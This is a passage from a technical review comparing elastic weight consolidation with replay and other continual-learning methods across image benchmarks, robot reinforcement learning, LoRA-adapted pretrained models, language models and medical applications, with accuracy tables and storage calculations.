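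One re-evaluation trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, with replay buffers of 2,000 and 4,000 images. Replay's lead shrank as repetition increased, but the other methods needed a lot of repetition to catch up. Learning without Forgetting benefited most and overtook replay on Tiny ImageNet.

EWC gained much less from its penalty than from repetition. Hemati and colleagues tried penalty strengths of 0.1, 1, 10 and 100, and the weakest worked best on both photo datasets. Larger values could lower accuracy to the level of fine-tuning. Ordinary fine-tuning also accumulated knowledge in these streams, so repetition narrowed the gap with replay mainly by making protection less necessary.

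When classes repeat across stages, each class appears more often and can also be trained alongside more of the other classes. In split MNIST, only five of the 45 pairs of digits appear together in training. With four different digits in each of five stages, up to 30 pairs can appear together, which gives the network many comparisons between classes that it would otherwise miss.

An experiment by Farquhar and Gal suggests that these comparisons matter. They cycled through the five tasks of split MNIST five times with the same pairs of digits, so old classes returned but a 3 still never appeared in the same task as an 8. Penalty methods continued to do badly without task identity. The two experiments differ in too many ways to isolate the cause, but returning classes seem to help more when they are grouped with different classes than before.

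### What each method stores

Comparisons that give replay a buffer and EWC nothing can look unfair to EWC. But the importance value and old value that online EWC keeps for each weight take up space too. For the digit classifier with two hidden layers of 400 units, there are 478,410 weights. At four bytes per number, the extra storage is

$$478{,}410 \times 2 \times 4 = 3{,}827{,}280 \text{ bytes}$$

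or about 3.8 megabytes. An MNIST image takes 784 bytes at one byte per pixel, so the same space holds almost 4,900 images. The table repeats the calculation for a ResNet-18 with about 11 million weights, using uncompressed images and ignoring their labels.

| | Digit classifier, MNIST | ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online EWC's extra storage | 3.8 MB | 88 MB | 88 MB |
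| One image | 784 bytes | 3,072 bytes | 150,528 bytes |
| Images that fit in the same space | about 4,900 | about 28,600 | about 585 |
| Share of the training set | 8% | 57% | 0.05% |

For CIFAR-100, equal memory would allow about 286 images per class, far more than the 20 that many benchmarks permit, so it would probably widen replay's lead there. For ImageNet, with 1,000 classes and images of 224 by 224 pixels, it would allow fewer than one image per class. Compressed images would take several times less space, but importance values stored at lower precision might too.

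Hsu and colleagues ran this comparison on MNIST. They padded the images, so online EWC had to store 1,139,200 extra numbers. The same memory held about 1,100 images with pixels stored as four-byte numbers, or 4,400 with one byte per pixel. Giving both methods equal memory did not narrow the gap. On class-incremental split MNIST, replay scored 90.8% with the smaller number of images and 95.6% with the larger, against 19.8% for online EWC.

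### Computation and large buffers

Replay usually takes more computation, because each training step also processes old images, and generative replay must also train a generator. EWC adds only a small calculation for each weight during training, plus one pass over each task's data right after the network learns that task.

Farquhar and Gal compared training time and accuracy on class-incremental split MNIST. Variational continual learning with stored digits took about 7 minutes. Generative replay reached 96% accuracy in 52 minutes, 34 of which were spent training the generators. A shorter version reached 90% in 10 minutes in total. Variational continual learning didn't reach good accuracy with any of the settings they tried, however long it trained. Replay's extra computation may make it unattractive in some applications, but it doesn't explain the accuracy gap.

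*Memory Is Not the Bottleneck* puts storage at under $25 per terabyte per month and rental of a machine with eight A100 processors at over $30 an hour. A terabyte could hold about 6,500 copies of the CIFAR-100 training set. At these prices, a strict limit on stored images makes little economic sense unless a device is very small or a rule forbids storage.

In *Computationally Budgeted Continual Learning* (2023), Prabhu and colleagues limited computation instead of storage and found that plain replay, which draws stored examples uniformly at random, performed better than more elaborate methods. They mainly studied ways of improving on replay, so their results bear less directly on EWC.

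On CIFAR-100 split into ten tasks, *Memory Is Not the Bottleneck* reports that storing more images reduced forgetting but also lowered accuracy on new tasks and slowed convergence. New images make up about 74% of the data available during the last task when the buffer holds 20 images per old class, but only 10% when it holds every old image. Old data then dominate training unless the experimenter fixes the ratio of old to new images in each batch.

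Some of the lower accuracy on new tasks may be harmless. A network with few old examples tends to choose recent classes too often, which inflates its accuracy on the newest task, and a balanced buffer removes that advantage. The slower convergence suggests a real loss of plasticity as well, and resetting the weights before each task restored fast learning. Even so, plain replay with a large buffer matched or beat several more complicated methods while using a fraction of their training compute.

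Prabhu, Torr and Dokania introduced GDumb in 2020 as a deliberately crude baseline. It fills a buffer with equal numbers of images from each class as the data arrive, then trains a new network from scratch on the buffer alone when predictions are needed. It was competitive with many specialized continual learning methods on the benchmarks used to evaluate them.

GDumb carries no weights from one task to the next, so it has nothing to protect from forgetting. Its success suggests that much of replay's lead in class-incremental learning could come simply from training on labelled examples of every class together. It also shows that a method can score well on a benchmark more by storing examples than by learning continually.

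### When old data may not be kept

Some learners can't use a replay buffer at all. Farquhar and Gal give the example of a diagnostic system that one hospital trains and another refines, when patient records aren't allowed to leave the first hospital. Storing even a few records could break privacy law. The second hospital couldn't use replay, so ranking EWC below it wouldn't help the hospital choose among the permitted methods. Liu and Chang similarly warn against comparing exemplar-free methods directly with methods that store images.

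The comparison can still show how much accuracy is lost under a rule against keeping old data. In Hsu and colleagues' results, the best method that kept no old images or generator scored 24.2% on class-incremental split MNIST, while replay scored 90.8%. A hospital deciding whether to seek permission to keep a few records would want to know about a difference that large.

EWC is a poor measure of how much accuracy is lost by deleting old data, because other exemplar-free methods do much better. Kim and colleagues combined task-specific masks with out-of-distribution detection and came within a point of DER++ on five-task MNIST without storing any images. Most of EWC's shortfall on MNIST is therefore due to EWC itself rather than to deleting the data.

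Generative replay complicates the objection further, because in van de Ven and Tolias's main comparison it stored no real images and still beat EWC by about 71 points on class-incremental split MNIST. A hospital might still be unable to use it, since a generator may reproduce details of the records it learned from. The same concern applies in principle to any trained network. Farquhar and Gal suggest tracking differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much a model can reveal about any one person in its training data.

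### How the gap moves

The scores from Hsu and colleagues show how much some of these choices change the gap, in percentage points, between EWC and plain replay within a single study.

| Change in the protocol | Condition | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split MNIST in place of permuted MNIST | domain-incremental | 4 | 36 |
| One byte per stored pixel in place of four, split MNIST | class-incremental | 71 | 76 |
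| All output units active from the start, split MNIST | class-incremental | 71 | 70 |
| All output units active from the start, permuted MNIST | class-incremental | 70 | 4 |

Searching more widely for $\lambda$ narrows the gap between importance penalties and replay when the network is given the task identity. Letting classes reappear also narrows it, if they repeat often enough. Replacing permuted MNIST with tasks that resemble each other widens the gap. Accounting for memory use widens it for small images but could narrow it for large photographs. Tuning without access to future tasks would probably hurt EWC more than replay, though nobody has measured this directly.

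Importance penalties stay near 20% accuracy on class-incremental split MNIST under every change that keeps its tasks and its choice of ten answers: stronger penalties, simpler baselines, equal memory, longer training and extra output units. The large improvement on permuted MNIST shows that importance penalties don't always fail without task identity. The failure on split MNIST seems to depend on new classes that look like old ones and never appear alongside them in training.

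## Evidence from reinforcement learning and large pretrained models

If replay does better only because old and new classes compete for the same outputs, its advantage should disappear in reinforcement learning, where tasks have no classes. On one robotics benchmark, EWC performs far better than replay, the reverse of the usual ranking.

### Continual World

*Continual World* trains a simulated robot arm on ten tasks, such as hammering, closing a tap and pulling out a peg, and then repeats all ten. Each of the 20 stages lasts a million steps. The network receives 12 numbers giving the positions of the gripper, the objects and the goal, and it outputs a movement. Each stage has its own output head, so the test is task-incremental. The task can't be identified from the 12 numbers alone.

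The learning algorithm, soft actor-critic, trains two networks. The actor chooses the robot's movements, and the critic predicts how much reward a movement will eventually bring. The actor learns to choose movements for which the critic predicts high reward. After training, the robot needs only the actor.

The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over tasks and 20 random seeds. The last column adds forgetting to final success.

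| Method | Final success | Forgetting | Success just after learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 5 | 73 | 78 |
| L2 penalty | 43 | 2 | 45 |
| EWC | 60 | 2 | 62 |
| MAS | 51 | 0 | 51 |
| A-GEM | 7 | 71 | 78 |
| Replay of all past experience | 12 | 7 | 19 |
| PackNet | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| Joint training | 51 | – | – |
| Joint training, rescaled rewards | 65 | – | – |

PackNet, the best method, reserves a small set of weights for each task and freezes them afterwards, so it needs to know the task.

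EWC beat replay by 48 points, even though the replay buffer held all 20 million steps of experience and replay took about twice as long to train. Replay learned the tasks poorly to begin with, averaging only 19% success right after training on each one, so it had little to forget. EWC retained nearly everything it learned, but its success rate right after training was 16 points lower than fine-tuning's, which suggests that its penalty made new tasks somewhat harder to learn.

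Joint training also did badly. On image benchmarks it is the upper bound for replay, but here EWC beat ordinary joint training and came within five points of joint training with rescaled rewards. The tasks have rewards on different scales, which makes it hard for one network to learn them all together. Replay helps less when joint training works poorly.

### Why replay failed on the robot tasks

The benchmark's designers suspect that the critic explains the gap between the penalty methods and replay. They applied EWC and the other penalties only to the actor and let the critic adapt freely to the current task, whereas their replay methods trained both networks on old experience. To test whether constraining the critic does harm, they extended EWC's penalty to it and retuned the penalty's strength. Success was far lower than with ordinary EWC. This supports their suspicion, but they didn't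 test a replay method that trains only the actor on old experience.

The mix of old and new data may also have hurt replay. If the learner samples evenly from all past experience, only one example in 20 comes from the current task at the end of the twentieth stage, or about 26 in a batch of 512, and the share is lower earlier in the stage. Replay did no better than fine-tuning with batches of 128, but its best runs reached 10% to 15% with batches of 512. The designers suggest that larger batches helped because they contained a better balance of tasks.

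Wołczyk, Pascanu and colleagues (2022) later overturned the ranking on the same benchmark in *Disentangling Transfer in Continual Reinforcement Learning*. They rehearsed old tasks by behavioral cloning, which trains the actor to keep behaving as it did before. This did better than the other methods they considered, including EWC, MAS, PackNet and replay of all past experience. They also found that regularizing the critic typically didn't help.

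The best combination reached 87% success, against PackNet's 80%. It also tries the old policies at the start of each task and uses the best one to collect the first data, so rehearsal doesn't account for the whole gain. Still, the form of replay that EWC beat by a large margin in the original benchmark seems to have been poorly designed.

According to *Lifelong Reinforcement Learning with Modulating Masks* (2022), the first version of the robot environments also had errors in its reward functions, which a later version fixed. All the methods in the table faced the same errors, so it's unclear whether fixing them would change the ranking.

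### Replay in mazes and Atari games

Rolnick, Ahuja and colleagues (2018), in *Experience Replay for Continual Learning*, introduced a method called CLEAR, which trains on a mixture of new and stored experience. For stored experience, CLEAR adds a term that keeps the network's behaviour close to what it was:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cloning}} = \sum_a \mu(a \mid h)\,\log\frac{\mu(a \mid h)}{\pi_\theta(a \mid h)}$$

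Here $h$ is the network's internal state, $\mu(a \mid h)$ is the probability it gave to action $a$ when it stored the experience, and $\pi_\theta(a \mid h)$ is the probability it gives now. The term is zero when the two agree. A second term does the same for the predicted rewards. Like DER++, CLEAR trains the network both on old examples and to reproduce its old outputs. It doesn't use task identity or require information about when the task changes.

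Rolnick and colleagues first tested it on three tasks in 3D mazes, presented in a repeating cycle. The scores are average rewards over the whole of training:

| Training | Exploring | Collecting objects | Using keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate network per task | 29.2 | 8.8 | 19.9 |
| Joint training | 32.4 | 8.8 | 20.6 |
| Fine-tuning | 18.0 | 5.0 | 10.9 |
| CLEAR, half new and half replayed | 31.4 | 8.0 | 18.1 |
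| CLEAR without cloning | 28.7 | 7.8 | 16.6 |
| CLEAR, replayed experience only | 31.1 | 7.5 | 13.4 |
| CLEAR, small buffer | 30.3 | 8.0 | 18.1 |

Joint training worked as well as separate networks here, and replay came close to both. A small replay buffer that held about one in 200 of the network's experiences did almost as well as a large one.

Rolnick and colleagues then inserted a fourth task at different points in the cycle. When half the training data were new, the network learned this task equally well no matter when it appeared. When all the data came from the buffer, the network did worse on it the later it appeared, because it then made up a smaller share of the buffer. The robot benchmark's replay method probably had the same problem, though the two studies used different learning algorithms.

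"Experience Replay for Continual Learning" compared CLEAR with EWC on the sequence of Atari games that Schwarz and colleagues had used, with matching networks and settings. CLEAR did significantly better than EWC and slightly better than Progress & Compress. Unlike CLEAR, both of those methods needed a signal when the game changed. A single network had to play every game, so for CLEAR the test resembles the domain-incremental condition.

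The result has some weaknesses. Each experiment had only three runs, and by default the buffer could hold half of all the frames the network trained on. The comparison averaged reward over all of training, which favours fast learners. Fine-tuning beat EWC on some games by this measure because it quickly relearned them when they came back. Schwarz and colleagues had found that EWC reached only about half the normal score on a new game, so slow learning may explain part of EWC's deficit.

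### Robots that follow written instructions

Many recent robot-learning studies use vision-language-action models, pretrained networks that take camera images and a written instruction and output movements. The instruction specifies the task, so the model effectively receives the task identity. Replay in this setting requires storing demonstrations of old tasks, which can be long sequences of images and actions.

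According to *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026), how well replay protects against forgetting depends on what the stored experience preserves from earlier learning. In *Beyond Expert Replay*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) give an example in which a small buffer preserved too little. With few stored frames per task, the robot could respond to an old instruction by pursuing a goal it had learned later. This resembles a classifier labelling old images as new classes, except that the robot was told which task to perform.

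Their remedy freezes a copy of the model before each new task, pairs old instructions with current camera images, and trains the model to match the copy's responses to these pairs. Like Learning without Forgetting, this preserves old responses on new inputs, so it needs no additional stored demonstrations.

The choice of stored frames also matters. *PHASER* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides each demonstration into phases instead of sampling it uniformly, which raised average success by up to 31% over ordinary replay with the same budget. A comparison between EWC and replay could therefore give quite different results depending on how the experimenter fills the buffer.

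*RECALL* (2026) compares EWC with replay, using several mixtures of old and new data, on a vision-language-action model. It also tests fine-tuning at a constant learning rate 100 to 1,000 times lower than usual. This is a useful control because a penalty can reduce forgetting simply by keeping the weight changes small. If slow fine-tuning retained as much as EWC, the importance values would have contributed little.

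There may sometimes be little forgetting to prevent. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) makes this claim in its title, and *RIFAR* (2026) cites another study that found limited forgetting when such models learned through low-rank adapters and reinforcement learning. A tie between EWC and replay on such a model would be weak evidence for EWC, as was the tie on split CIFAR-10 with pretrained features.

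### EWC on low-rank adapters

EWC stores two extra numbers per weight, which takes a lot of memory for a large pretrained model. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a way to train such models with less memory. It freezes a layer's weight matrix $W$ and learns a change to it as the product of two thin matrices, $A$ and $B$. A layer with 768 inputs and 768 outputs has 589,824 weights, but at rank 10, $A$ and $B$ contain 15,360 numbers in total.

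Most continual learning methods based on LoRA give each task its own pair of matrices, so their storage grows with every task. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Weight Regularization for Low-Rank Continual Learning*, train a single pair under an EWC penalty:

$$\mathcal{L}(A, B) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{new}}(A, B) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_{i,j} \tilde{F}_{ij}\,(AB)_{ij}^2$$

where $\tilde{F}$ is a running sum of Fisher values like the one in online EWC. After each task they add $AB$ to $W$ and start a new pair whose product is zero. The penalty then measures movement from the latest weights without a second copy of them. Between tasks, the method stores only the current weights and one Fisher value per weight, however many tasks there have been.

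The Fisher values apply to the product $AB$ because penalizing $A$ and $B$ separately can discourage changes that have no effect on the network. For example, if $A$ and $B$ are single numbers, moving from $A = B = 1$ to $A = 2$, $B = 0.5$ leaves the product unchanged, but separate penalties would apply to both changes. On CIFAR-100, accuracy was 83.0% without a penalty, 86.4% with separate penalties and 87.9% with a penalty on the product.

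Zheng and colleagues tested the method in the class-incremental condition without storing any old images. They used a vision transformer pretrained on a large version of ImageNet. CIFAR-100, ImageNet-R (artistic renderings) and ImageNet-A (photographs that often fool standard networks) had ten tasks each. DomainNet, with 345 classes in six visual styles, had five. These are final accuracies in percent, averaged over five runs:

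| Method | CIFAR-100 | DomainNet | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 79.1 | 65.6 | 60.4 | 32.9 |
| LoRA, no protection | 83.0 | 69.8 | 64.9 | 40.0 |
| InfLoRA | 86.3 | 71.0 | 74.4 | 50.8 |
| SD-LoRA | 86.8 | 71.3 | 72.9 | 55.2 |
| CL-LoRA | 87.7 | 71.1 | 78.7 | 57.6 |
| EWC with LoRA | 87.9 | 73.5 | 72.9 | 59.9 |
| Joint training | 92.8 | 76.8 | 81.7 | 65.0 |

The penalty closed about half the gap between unprotected LoRA and joint training on the first three datasets and about 80% of it on ImageNet-A. It had the highest score on three of the four datasets, though its lead on CIFAR-100 was within the variation between runs. On ImageNet-R it trailed CL-LoRA by almost six points, mainly because it learned new tasks less well. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the variety of styles in ImageNet-R makes regularization less effective.

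So an importance penalty can be useful without task identity. But the comparison did not include a replay method, and forgetting was mild even without the penalty. Plain fine-tuning scored 79.1% on CIFAR-100, compared with 7.9% when Masana and colleagues trained a network from scratch on the same number of tasks.

Good pretrained features alone probably can't explain that difference, because de Haan and colleagues also used them and still found that fine-tuning and EWC scored near 20% on split CIFAR-10. A different treatment of the output layer, such as a softmax limited to each task's own classes, might explain the rest.

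LoRA itself also gives some protection against forgetting. Without any penalty, a rank of 1 led to less forgetting on CIFAR-100 than a rank of 16 and slightly higher final accuracy, because the weights could move in fewer directions.

#### Fisher values in a pretrained model

Zheng and colleagues also tested whether errors in estimating the Fisher values, a suspected fault of EWC, reduce accuracy in this setting. They compared four ways of computing these values on CIFAR-100. The exact calculation gave 88.3% accuracy and the empirical Fisher 87.9%, each at its own best penalty strength, and those strengths differed by a factor of 100. Estimation error therefore made little difference to accuracy after tuning, although the comparison didn't include squared mini-batch gradients.

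Second, they checked whether the stored importance values went stale by recalculating the Fisher values on old data as training went on. The overall size of the values fluctuated around its original level. Their pattern gradually drifted from the stored one, but the ranking of weights by importance changed much less. The stored values became only fairly mildly stale here, perhaps because the pretrained model needed only small changes.

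### Language models

The same method works on text. Zheng and colleagues trained two language models on four text-classification datasets in three orders. On T5-large, EWC with LoRA averaged 76.4%, against 75.0% for O-LoRA, which keeps each task's weight changes orthogonal to earlier ones. On a Llama model with about a billion parameters, EWC with LoRA averaged 63.1%, against 60.3% for the better of two other LoRA methods. Neither comparison included replay, nor did Liu and Chang's vision-language experiment.

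The computing resources EWC requires discourage researchers from testing it in continued pretraining, where a language model keeps learning to predict text from new sources. *When to Review* (2026), a study of how often to repeat old text, uses EWC as a baseline for small image and tabular models but not in its language-model experiments. It describes such penalties as needing significantly more computing resources in that setting.

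Replay's storage advantage is also larger for text than for images. EWC stores two extra numbers per weight, which take up 8 gigabytes for a model with a billion weights, at four bytes per number. The same space holds two billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of old text at four bytes per token.

Replay clearly helps in continued pretraining. *Revisiting Replay and Gradient Alignment for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* (2025) trained models on English web text, then French, then German. The table shows the loss on each language after all three stages, so lower is better:

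| Model and share of replay | English | French | German | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99 million weights, none | 4.70 | 2.40 | 2.60 | 3.23 |
| 99 million weights, 25% | 4.03 | 2.28 | 2.27 | 2.86 |
| 99 million weights, 50% | 3.60 | 2.00 | 2.36 | 2.65 |
| 560 million weights, none | 4.20 | 2.10 | 2.40 | 2.90 |

With 25% replay, the small model slightly outperformed a model more than five times its size that had no replay. Replay also improved the result for German, the newest language, so in this case remembering English and French didn't hinder new learning. The model receives no language label, but the language is identifiable from the text.

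The benefit of replay can depend heavily on the task sequence. *Continual-learning for Modelling Low-Resource Languages* (2026), which includes EWC among its comparison methods, trained small adapters on a multilingual dataset of commands to digital assistants. Adding replay raised average accuracy from 62.3% to 89.6% when the order was English, French, Spanish. When Spanish came before French, accuracy was 81.6% without replay and 89.9% with it. For English, Thai and Korean, the gain was only 1.3 points, so testing only that sequence might suggest that the choice of method matters little.

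### Blood flow and brain scans

Two scientific applications have no classes. In one, a blood-flow experiment, Elhadidy and colleagues found that replay retained old configurations better than EWC did. They trained a network to predict the stress on the vessel wall from five maps of how a dissolved substance spreads through the aneurysm. The network was a Fourier neural operator, which learns to turn one field of values into another, partly by working on the field's wave-like components.

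EWC and replay both update a single network that produces the same kind of map in every task, so neither needs task identity at test time. Replay's advantage here therefore can't come from competition between class outputs. Old simulations were available for replay, though Elhadidy and colleagues note that access to earlier data can be restricted in practice. The evidence on learning new tasks is thin because each new configuration had eight simulations for training and only two for testing. Retention of the original configuration is better measured, with 40 test simulations.

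The other application is a model of brain scans. *A continually expandable foundation model for brain imaging* (Mamalakis, Jimenez-Mesa and colleagues, 2026) describes a network trained to compress and rebuild three-dimensional MRI scans. After pretraining on a mostly healthy population, the network was trained on four groups of scans in turn: healthy ageing, neurodegenerative disease, developmental and psychiatric conditions, and brain tumours. It rebuilds whatever scan it receives, so it doesn't need to select among the outputs of different tasks.

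They compared EWC with plain sequential training and with their own method, which freezes the parts of the network that matter most to earlier groups. One measure of forgetting used the peak signal-to-noise ratio, which falls by 10 decibels when the mean squared error grows tenfold. Forgetting was 10.2 decibels under EWC, 5.9 under plain sequential training and almost zero under their method. When the network took two images at once, forgetting rose to 12.1 decibels under EWC and fell to 3.0 under sequential training.

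EWC did worse than having no protection. This is odd because EWC with a strength of zero is plain sequential training, so a search for the strength that minimized this kind of forgetting should have found something at least as good. The choice of measure may be part of the reason. EWC scored 0.835 on structural similarity, which compares local patterns in two images, slightly above sequential training's 0.829 and the new method's 0.810. The network was also trained to maximize structural similarity. EWC protects weights according to their effect on the training objective, so it may have preserved patterns while letting the brightness of individual points drift.

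This comparison included no replay method. Mamalakis and colleagues measured forgetting on the earlier groups after each stage, so at least some old scans were still available and they could have included a replay baseline. A hospital that had to delete its old scans couldn't use replay, but EWC's result suggests that a penalty isn't automatically a safe substitute.

### Where penalties are competitive

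Replay still leads when classes don't compete with each other. It beat EWC on Atari games and in predicting blood flow, and the better form of replay beat EWC on the robot tasks. Storing real experience evidently has other benefits, such as allowing old performance to be measured at the current weights. It's hard to say how much smaller the lead is than in class-incremental image tests, because success rates, game rewards and flow errors aren't on a common scale.

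The case for penalties is strongest where training on old and new data together is difficult. On the robot benchmark, EWC performed almost as well as joint training and far better than a replay method that put extra demands on the critic and trained on too little new data. But its advantage over replay depended on the replay design and disappeared within about a year.

Importance penalties are more promising for pretrained models. These models need smaller weight changes, which suits a penalty that is accurate only near the old weights, and EWC with LoRA did well against other methods that store no examples. But the results lack a replay baseline on the same pretrained model with the same output layer, so they support EWC as a good choice when old data can't be kept but don't show that it matches replay.

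The direct comparisons on robot tasks, Atari games and blood flow were all run in simulation, so they provide little evidence about deployed systems, where a developer may not know when the task changes and can't rerun the whole sequence to tune the penalty strength.
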